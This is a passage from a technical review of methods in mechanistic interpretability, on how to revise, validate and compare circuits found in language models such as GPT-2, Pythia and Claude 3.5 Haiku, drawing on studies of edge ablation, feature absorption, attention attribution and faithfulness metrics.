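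Testing edges by removing them one at a time from an otherwise intact circuit can make an edge that leads to a backup component look as useless as a random one. Before dropping an edge, researchers should remove its likely substitutes and test it again. They should also retest the circuit after dropping several edges, because small losses add up.

### Extending the circuit or narrowing the claim

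If the model only rules out repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. The explanation correctly predicted this weakness, but the proposed algorithm can't explain how the model was still right on the other 77% of prompts.

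Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. They used 200 prompts of each type and measured the average logit difference:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject twice, indirect object once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
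| Subject twice, indirect object three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the circuit did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit includes the paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, but not the equivalent paths from other words. This hardly matters on the original prompts, where John is the only repeated name. When Mary is repeated too, the ablation hides the second "Mary", so the circuit rules out only John. One S-inhibition head attended about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to John in the circuit.

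The researchers then restored the missing paths. For prompts in which both names appeared twice, they added ten edges, all carrying information from the second "Mary". For prompts with three mentions of Mary, they added those ten and another ten for the third mention. The circuit grew from 110 edges to 120 and then 130, but kept the same 26 heads.

The revision helps much more on prompts with three mentions of Mary than on prompts with two. The gap between the circuit and the model shrinks from 1.95 to 0.25 with three mentions, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 with two, where the circuit goes from scoring too high to scoring too low. For prompts with two mentions, the best evidence for the revision is the patching, which showed that the paths from the second "Mary" affect the full model's output. These paths make the right answer less likely, as expected if the model partly rules Mary out.

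The new edges also change the explanation. The model seems to suppress each repeated name to some degree, instead of removing every repeated name as the original algorithm did, and the order of the names affects which one it suppresses more. One previous-token head attends more to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the indirect object. Nainani and colleagues did not work out the rest of this process.

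Extending the circuit made sense here because the same heads do the same jobs on the new prompts. If the new prompts had needed mostly different heads, it would have been better to limit the original claim to sentences with one repeated name and look for a second circuit. Merging the two would have hidden the difference between them, as it did with addition and entity binding.

### Splitting a part by position

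The repair worked because the circuit treats the same head at different word positions as different nodes. Many automatic searches instead add up each edge's score over all positions, so they can only include an edge at every position or at none.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result from adding up an edge's scores across words. If an edge scores 5 at one word and −5 at another, its total is 0, so the search drops it even though it matters at both words. An edge that scores 0.3 at each of 20 words has a total of 6, so it ranks above an edge that scores 5 at only one word, even though it has little effect at any one word.

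Both errors occur in practice. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task twice, once letting opposite scores cancel across positions and once preventing it. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of the data. Their test for the second error gave similar figures, 17.5% and 3.6%.

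Their method scores each edge separately at each position, including edges between positions, which pass through attention heads. For each head and each pair of positions, it estimates the effects of changing the query at the later position and the key and value at the earlier one. On a task where the model completes a range of years, the resulting circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

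Real prompts vary in length, which makes positions harder to compare than when every prompt comes from one template. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be the subject span, and "Black Plague" would fill the same span in another prompt. The method adds up the edge scores within each span and averages the totals over prompts.

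The choice of spans affects how faithful a circuit is. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to define spans for the years task, it put all four digits of the first year in one span. Human researchers had separated the century from the last two digits, which the model has to compare. Claude made the same division once the researchers also told it which tokens most affected the model's output, and the smaller circuits based on its spans then became more faithful. The method still requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, so it can't combine sentences with different structures.

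### Merging features that share a job

Dictionary features often divide a concept more finely than the explanation needs, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". An explanation of how a model names a word's first letter should probably merge the two features, while an explanation of capitalisation should keep them separate.

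Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a simple classifier on the most useful feature and then on the best two. If the second feature makes the classifier much more accurate, it probably covers cases that the first one misses. This is a good way to find features that might belong together, but they still need a causal test. The two "green" features described earlier responded to the same word, but merging them would have hidden that one helped the model name colours and the other helped it write colour codes.

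Feature absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a general feature stops responding to some of its examples because a more specific feature has taken over its role. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to words starting with "s" but was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also supplied the information that the word starts with "s".

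Training encourages absorption because it rewards using fewer features. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate features would reconstruct it with a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions could reconstruct it equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Switching off "starts with s" whenever the word is "short" can therefore lower the training penalty.

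Chanin and colleagues used a small artificial example to show that absorption depends on how the concepts are related. A dictionary trained on four independent features recovered all of them. When they changed the data so that one feature appeared only alongside another, the dictionary merged the two directions, and its unit for the more general feature stopped responding when both were present. They then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't solve the problem.

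Absorption can mislead a researcher revising a circuit. On the word "short", the graph shows no "starts with s" feature, so the researcher might remove that step from the explanation. They might also drop the "short" feature because its label has nothing to do with spelling. Ablating the "short" feature would reveal the mistake. Chanin and colleagues found that this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed only its "starts with s" component, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

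Splitting can also make one mechanism look like several. No single feature is active on all twelve of the earlier prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Their graphs could therefore seem to show different mechanisms, even if they differ only in which narrow feature promotes the word. Grouping these features into a "say during" supernode makes the graphs comparable.

Ameisen and colleagues note that grouping features this way takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Grouping also makes it harder to test whether a mechanism is general, because different members of the group are active on different prompts. If suppressing three of the features works on one prompt and fails on another, the mechanism may have changed, or the second prompt may use a fourth feature missing from the group. With absorbed features, suppressing the whole "short" feature removes the word's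 meaning along with its first letter, so a researcher testing the spelling step should remove only the component that the group shares.

A smaller dictionary would have broader features but would capture less of the computation. Newer training methods are meant to avoid this trade-off. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy so that general and specific ones can coexist, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features.

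### When tracing stops at error nodes

Some parts are missing from a feature graph because the method can't show them, so changing the pruning threshold won't add them. Error nodes are the most visible case. They affect other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced backward to one ends there.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes hide nearly everything. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a malicious Office macro, in a prompt with scrambled spelling and random capital letters. The model refused. The graph shows refusal features on the tokens just before the reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so researchers can't trace how the model recognised the request as harmful. The dictionary's training data probably contained little text like this, so the dictionary couldn't reconstruct the activations well.

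Better dictionaries reduce the problem only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a cross-layer transcoder use more features in some layers than in others. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the graph completeness score by 0.008 compared with a version that uses a fixed number per layer. The graphs still need an error node at every layer and token position.

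When most paths end in errors, it is better to narrow the claim than to build a story from the few features that remain. For the scrambled request, a supported claim would be that certain features lead to the refusal, but that their causes are unknown. Researchers can still find which words and layers those causes lie in by patching in whole activations, errors included, from a harmless request with similar scrambling. This would not show what the activations represent.

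### Explaining where attention heads look

Attribution graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to one word rather than another, because they hold the attention patterns constant. For some behaviours this is the most important part. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information from the earlier "Sally" reaches the output, but not why attention heads attended to it.

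The same thing happens when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to add this step. A head decides how much to attend from one position to another by calculating a score from the residual stream at both. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

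contribution of a pair = activation of the feature doing the looking × activation of the feature being looked at × weight between them

The score also includes terms for the constant biases and the reconstruction errors. Suppose an "Aunt" feature at the end of the prompt has an activation of 2. On "Sally", a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has an activation of 3 and a "first name" feature has an activation of 1. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, the two pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 and 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the other terms add 0.3, the score is 3.5, and most of it comes from the pair of "Aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle".

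The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to find which heads' scores to examine. This is difficult with transcoders, because a huge number of chains of heads may connect two features several layers apart. They instead use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, the steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and the edges through them may apply only to the prompt under study.

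In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method found two stages. First, heads at "Sally" attend to a title before the name and copy over the information that it was "Aunt". Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads use them to decide where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

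In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But the method couldn't fully explain how the model marks 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other words.

When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. In both cases, information flows from similar features on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour is correct, and another does so when it is not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the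 information these heads use to decide where to attend was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds all the heads together into one edge would hide this difference, so here the edge needs to be split by head.

The explanation is still incomplete, because a head's attention to one word also depends on its scores for all the others, and the method doesn't automatically show which of those comparisons matter. In a prompt of 12 words, a word that scores 3.5 gets about 75% of the attention if every other word scores 0, but only about 43% if one other word also scores 3.5.

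A circuit may also contain too many heads and pairs of words to examine. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces their number by training the model further so that its heads attend to fewer words. Accounting for 90% of the attention-based effects took 16.1 times fewer pairs of words and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained GPT-2 than in the original. But the resulting circuits explain the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

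### Finding features that are switched off

A feature can matter because something has stopped it from being active. Attribution graphs show only active features, so they leave this out.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows an answer. It answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them.

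Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives an input of 3 from the question format and needs an input above 1 to become active. When the question names Batkin, nothing offsets that input, so the feature is active and appears in the graph. When the question names Jordan, other features contribute −4, which brings the total to −1. The feature is now inactive and disappears from the graph, along with the −4 that explains why the model answered.

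The researchers found these features by comparing the two prompts and looking for any active on at least one. They could then add the missing features to the Jordan graph and trace what had suppressed them. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, as predicted. But activating features for unfamiliar names on the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse, so the explanation is incomplete.

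This approach only works if the researcher can think of a prompt on which the missing feature would be active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating the active features to see which inactive ones switch on. That could find suppressed features without a second prompt, but a feature suppressed by two others might stay inactive when only one of them is ablated.

### Testing each revision on fresh prompts

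Every revision gives the researcher another chance to fit the circuit to accidents in the test prompts. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions of a circuit, all with a true faithfulness of 0.80, and the measured scores vary between sets of prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.86 on average, and the researcher would report an improvement even though none of the revisions helped. Versions of the same circuit usually have related errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the best score is still likely to be too high.

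Separating the prompts used for discovery from those used for testing doesn't fully prevent this. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* searched for circuits on 500 examples, tested them on the others, and reported the smallest circuit whose faithfulness on the test examples was at least 0.85. Because the test examples helped to choose the circuit, its score on them is not an independent measure. A third set of prompts, used only after the circuit's size was fixed, would have provided one.

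It therefore makes sense to keep three sets of prompts, one for finding the circuit, one for comparing revisions and one for the final result. If the researcher changes the circuit because it failed on the final set, that set becomes part of the development data, and the next version needs new prompts. These are easy to produce when a template can generate thousands of sentences. Keeping a list of rejected revisions also lets readers see how many attempts came before the reported score.

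Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation fits the data available when it was proposed from how well it predicts unseen data. An exception added to rescue an explanation can improve the fit without improving the predictions. A researcher who adds an edge because the circuit failed on ten prompts should predict where else that edge will matter. The edges from the second "Mary" passed such a test, because they were also needed when the name appeared three times.

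Fresh prompts should include new kinds of sentence as well as new words. More sentences from the original 15 templates would have helped Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness more precisely, but probably wouldn't have revealed the missing edges, because none of those templates repeats both names.

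## When different circuits explain the same behaviour

Repeating a circuit search on new prompts often returns a different circuit, even for the same task and model. If the model processes the new prompts differently, there are two mechanisms to explain. But if the search was noisy, or several sets of edges reproduce the behaviour equally well, the two circuits may describe the same mechanism.

Researchers usually compare circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 contain 140 different edges in total, so their index is 60/140, or 0.43.

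### Why repeated searches disagree

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits found by EAP-IG and related methods vary, using three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). When they resampled the prompts 100 times, with repeats allowed, and searched again each time, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones.

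Part of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers patched every edge in GPT-2 small without approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a small remaining error can still put an edge below the cutoff and leave it out of the circuit. Suppose the cutoff is 0.10, and the average and standard deviation of an edge's estimated effect are both 0.11. Over 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.011, so the edge falls below the cutoff in about 18% of samples. An edge whose average and standard deviation are both 0.20 almost never does.

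Search settings can matter even more. The researchers tried seven combinations of settings on a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completes a range of years. One combination produced a circuit with 10 edges. The most typical of the seven circuits had 28, and the two shared only 3. Yet their outputs differed from the full model's about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Low overlap between circuits is less informative when the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs disagreed with the full model's on 69–82% of prompts. These circuits match the model too rarely to count as competing explanations of its behaviour.

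### One mechanism drawn 75 ways

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether differences in circuit structure reflect differences in what the model does. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. Copying requires the same steps for common and rare words, so the researchers varied only how often the words appear in the models' training data. They made four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that samples from all four in proportion to frequency. Running ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits.

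The bands seem to have their own circuits when judged by structure alone. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between bands.

The researchers then tested whether the edges unique to one condition improve accuracy more on that condition than on the others. They started with the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. In the four smaller models, the gain on the other conditions was 81–96% of the gain on the condition the edges came from.

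An advantage of 1.6–2.9 points remained on the edges' own condition. It was not statistically significant under mean ablation, but the universal core barely worked under that ablation in the three largest models, so a small real difference between bands is still possible.

The universal core alone recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. One would expect this if some edges can replace each other, because each search would then keep only some of them and few would appear every time.

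In another test, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Using a prompt from the same band instead changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the test is better evidence that the models represent the answer the same way across bands than that they find it the same way.

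The circuits look specialised, but their functions don't differ accordingly, a pattern the researchers call phantom specialization. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94–99% of the benefit transferring between bands. One of the five models, though, kept a significant advantage of 1.9 points on the band used for the search.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a table it memorised in training. Six models learned both rules and passed an ablation check, which confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules.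 Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in this easy case where they use different kinds of component.

The negative result for frequency bands has limits. The circuits don't distinguish token positions, so two bands that use the same edge at different positions would appear interchangeable. The study also didn't examine features inside components, so the bands could send different information along the same edge. The transfer test could easily miss an advantage smaller than 1.3–2.6 points, depending on the model.

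### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

These comparisons kept only the edges that the search had selected, which is called edge-level evaluation. Many studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Hanna and colleagues write a component's input under edge-level evaluation as a sum over the components that send to it:

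input = sum of [i × z + (1 − i) × z′]

Here z is the sender's output in the current run, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not.

For example, suppose component A outputs 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Component B outputs half of what it receives from A, and the model's output is A + B. The search finds the edges from A to B and from B to the output, but misses the one from A to the output:

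| | A sends to the output | B sends to the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Circuit, edge-level | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit, source-level | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Source-level evaluation hides the missing edge. Because the circuit includes A's edge to B, the evaluation also restores A's direct edge to the output.

The effect is much larger in a real model, where each component can have hundreds of outgoing edges. Source-level evaluation raised the universal core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in the largest Pythia model, from about 12% at edge level, and by 22 points in the smallest. The universal core leaves out many necessary edges, so source-level evaluation can add less to the accuracy of a full circuit. Claims about how components are connected need edge-level scores, although source-level scores can support claims about which components matter.

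### When more data would not settle it

Better estimates and more prompts can reduce instability, but they can't solve non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria even with unlimited data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough to check every circuit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Researchers found 85 circuits in it that always gave the right answer. On average, they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that could implement them. They found 159 places that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

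Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic functions at once lowered the number, up to about four functions. XOR in a network with spare neurons is therefore close to a worst case, since its four inputs offer few ways to tell explanations apart. The counts also treat circuits that differ by one connection as separate. They prove that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't reliably indicate how many substantially different explanations exist in a language model.

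Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that explain its behaviour on the indirect-object task. They trained a mask to select edges, with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The team later found 20 good circuits. One had three edges, and the search still found another good circuit when any one of those edges was excluded.

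Chen and colleagues' own completeness test gives a reason to doubt their conclusion that the model normally has several mechanisms for the task. Removing the first circuit left 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Either the few shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what parts of GPT-2 can do in isolation than of what the model normally uses.

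Different groups of neurons can also have the same effect on a model's answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, including one in which the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before answering "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was given the first step's question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference on their own.

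These subsets need not be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the difference between the two answers' logits by 1. If the model prefers the right answer by 4.5, any five neurons can change the preference, so two groups can each do it without sharing neurons. If it prefers the right answer by 8.5, changing the preference takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Consistent with this, separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a difference below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

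### Prompt families

Some differences between circuits are informative. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. For each attention head, the method looks for a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending to a given word. Each edge in the circuit records the components it connects and the direction in the residual stream that carries the signal.

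The circuits formed recurring groups, or prompt families. They were grouped by which of the two names came first in GPT-2 small, and by the wording of the sentence in Pythia-160M. Random noise in the search would not produce groups that match a property of the prompts.

The signals suggest how the GPT-2 families differ. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the indirect object is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and one of the name movers attends to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Circuit diagrams that showed only heads would look similar despite these different computations, which is the reverse of phantom specialization.

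The evidence for two mechanisms is incomplete. A language model wrote and judged the signal descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed the interpretability test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether each family's circuit works on the other's prompts. A more direct test would swap the name mover's incoming signals between the families and check whether it still finds the right name.

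How similar two circuits look also depends on the units they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components were consistent within a task but overlapped heavily between tasks, and removing them reduced performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Removing circuits made of neurons reduced performance on their own task much more than on others, but few of the neurons recurred across prompts for the same task.

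### Repeating the search and comparing the results

To tell a different mechanism from a different drawing of the same one, researchers can follow four steps:

1. Repeat the search with different random seeds and new samples of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 100 edges would need to share about 89 to reach that. So many repeats are practical with gradient methods but expensive with ACDC, which took about 736 GPU-hours to find the 75 copying circuits.

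2. Report how often each edge appears, and combine the edges found in most searches into a consensus circuit. This circuit needs its own test. If three edges can replace each other and each search keeps one at random, each appears about a third of the time, so a majority rule could drop all three.

3. Run each circuit on the other's prompts, using edge-level evaluation and the same kind of ablation.

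4. Claim a distinct mechanism only if the circuits function differently.

The results of the third step might look like this for two circuits, P and Q, found on different prompts:

| P on its own prompts | P on Q's prompts | Q on its own prompts | Q on P's prompts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | One mechanism, drawn differently |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.25 | Different mechanisms |
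| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.65 | Q may lack parts that P includes |

The result for the largest Pythia model was similar to the last row. Circuits for rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for common words had an accuracy of only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits, which explains the gap without assuming a second mechanism.

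Choosing the circuit with the best faithfulness score is not a safe alternative, because Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits can score higher. Choosing by overlap with a published circuit is no safer, since Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits shared many components with known circuits but were often less faithful than EAP-IG circuits.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

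Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they find as meaningful, but object to calling any of them "the" mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* asks whether researchers should define a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies between inputs.

In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues describe two positions. On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so several can be acceptable. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On the other view, the aim is to understand what a network computes, so incompatible explanations are a problem. Simplicity doesn't solve this problem, because it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's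 internal states and to give causal reasons for what it leaves out.

The seriousness of the problem depends on what the rival explanations disagree about. The copying circuits differ in many edges, but the previous-token heads and induction heads are concentrated in the universal core, so the account of how the model copies still holds even though no single list of edges is "the circuit". Explanations that propose different intermediate results conflict more seriously, and researchers should look for an intervention whose outcome they predict differently. In the XOR network, even a complete set of interchange interventions did not distinguish the two algorithms. Language models accept far more varied inputs, which give researchers more chances to tell explanations apart, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

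## Deciding whether the explanation is good enough

There is always another edge to check or another rival circuit to rule out, so researchers have to decide when to stop. The right stopping point depends on what they want to claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can stay unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| These parts matter here | Changing them affects the output on these prompts much more than changing random parts of the same number and kind | How the parts interact, and what else contributes |
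| This circuit suffices on this distribution | High faithfulness on fresh prompts, including the worst ones, with more than one kind of ablation | Whether the full model relies on this circuit |
| This is the mechanism | Completeness, correct predictions about intermediate steps, and tests that rule out rival explanations | Only details that the claim explicitly leaves out |
| This edit is safe | Tests of the edited model on the target behaviour, on other behaviours and on inputs chosen to make it fail | Possibly the whole mechanism |

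The last claim doesn't depend on the third. Researchers can test an edit thoroughly without knowing how the model works, and an edit based on a correct explanation can still do damage if the edited parts also serve other functions. The most common mistake is to test the second claim and then state the third.

### What a threshold measures

Many studies stop when faithfulness reaches a fixed value. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* kept the smallest circuit that reached 85%, following a procedure from Hanna and colleagues. The task was to continue a sentence with the right kind of noun, such as a person ("engineer") after "The bridge was inspected by the" or a thing ("storm") after "The bridge was flooded by the".

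Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges to reach the threshold, and the other three models needed 7–13%. But removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from any of the full models reduced faithfulness to below 0.1, while removing other sets of 20 had no comparable effect. This is strong evidence that those 20 edges matter, although a circuit must be much larger to suffice for the task.

The 85% also applies to selected prompts. The researchers kept only the 45–50% of the 9,532 pairs on which the model preferred a person for one sentence and a thing for the other. This is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds, but the circuit doesn't explain what happens on the rest.

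Circuits that met the same threshold also differed greatly in how well they worked elsewhere. The researchers tried them on new sentences, on the original sentences with names as the possible answers, and on new sentences with names. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets:

| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.95 (0.85) | 0.69 (1.00) | 0.05 (0.86) |
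| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 (0.92) | 0.83 (1.00) | 0.47 (0.84) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.17 (0.94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.33 (0.84) | 0.79 (1.00) | 0.52 (0.94) |

With both changes, every circuit failed on many prompts that the full model handled. The study therefore claims to have found a circuit for this behaviour, but not "the" circuit for animacy.

The 60–80% that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit measures explained variance, so it is not directly comparable with an 85% threshold for faithfulness. Suppose the full model scores 2, 3 and 4 on three prompts, and the fully ablated model scores 0 on all of them. A circuit that scores 3 every time has an average faithfulness of 1, because its average matches the full model's, but it explains none of the variance between prompts. A circuit that scores 1, 1.5 and 2 has a faithfulness of only 0.5, but its scores vary in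 exact proportion to the full model's.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis and will need calibrating against experience. Until then, a faithfulness of 86% is not meaningfully better than 84%.

### How an average hides failures

Three circuits with very different behaviour can have the same average faithfulness over 100 prompts:

| Circuit | Faithfulness on individual prompts | Average | Average distance from 1 | Worst prompt |
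|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 on all 100 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.98 on 90, −0.32 on 10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| C | 1.40 on 50, 0.30 on 50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Circuit A is slightly weak on every prompt. Circuit B is nearly perfect on most prompts but does worse than the fully ablated model on the rest, probably because it lacks a mechanism needed for them. Circuit C is rarely close to the model, but its errors go in opposite directions and partly cancel. Measuring each score's distance from 1 reveals C's errors, but telling A from B requires looking at the individual scores.

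Researchers also average faithfulness in two ways. The animacy study calculated faithfulness for each pair of prompts and then averaged the results, while other studies average the raw scores first and divide once. Suppose the full model's scores differ by 10 on one pair and the circuit recovers 9 of that, while on another pair they differ by 1 and the circuit recovers nothing. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.45, but dividing the totals gives 9/11, or 0.82. Averaging ratios gives every pair equal weight, so it is better at revealing failures on pairs with small differences. It is also less stable, because a very small difference can produce an extreme ratio.

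In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three published circuits matched the full model least. The circuits were for the indirect-object task, completing a range of years, and completing the documentation of a Python function. For each circuit, they resampled the activations outside it, measured the KL divergence between its output and the full model's on many prompts, and examined the prompts with the largest divergence. The indirect-object and documentation circuits behaved very differently from the model on some ordinary examples of their original tasks.

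Some of those failures may come from the replacement activations, since an unlucky sample can disturb a good circuit. Rerunning the worst prompts with new samples would help separate these failures from those caused by flaws in the circuit. If the same prompts fail every time, their shared features suggest what the circuit lacks.

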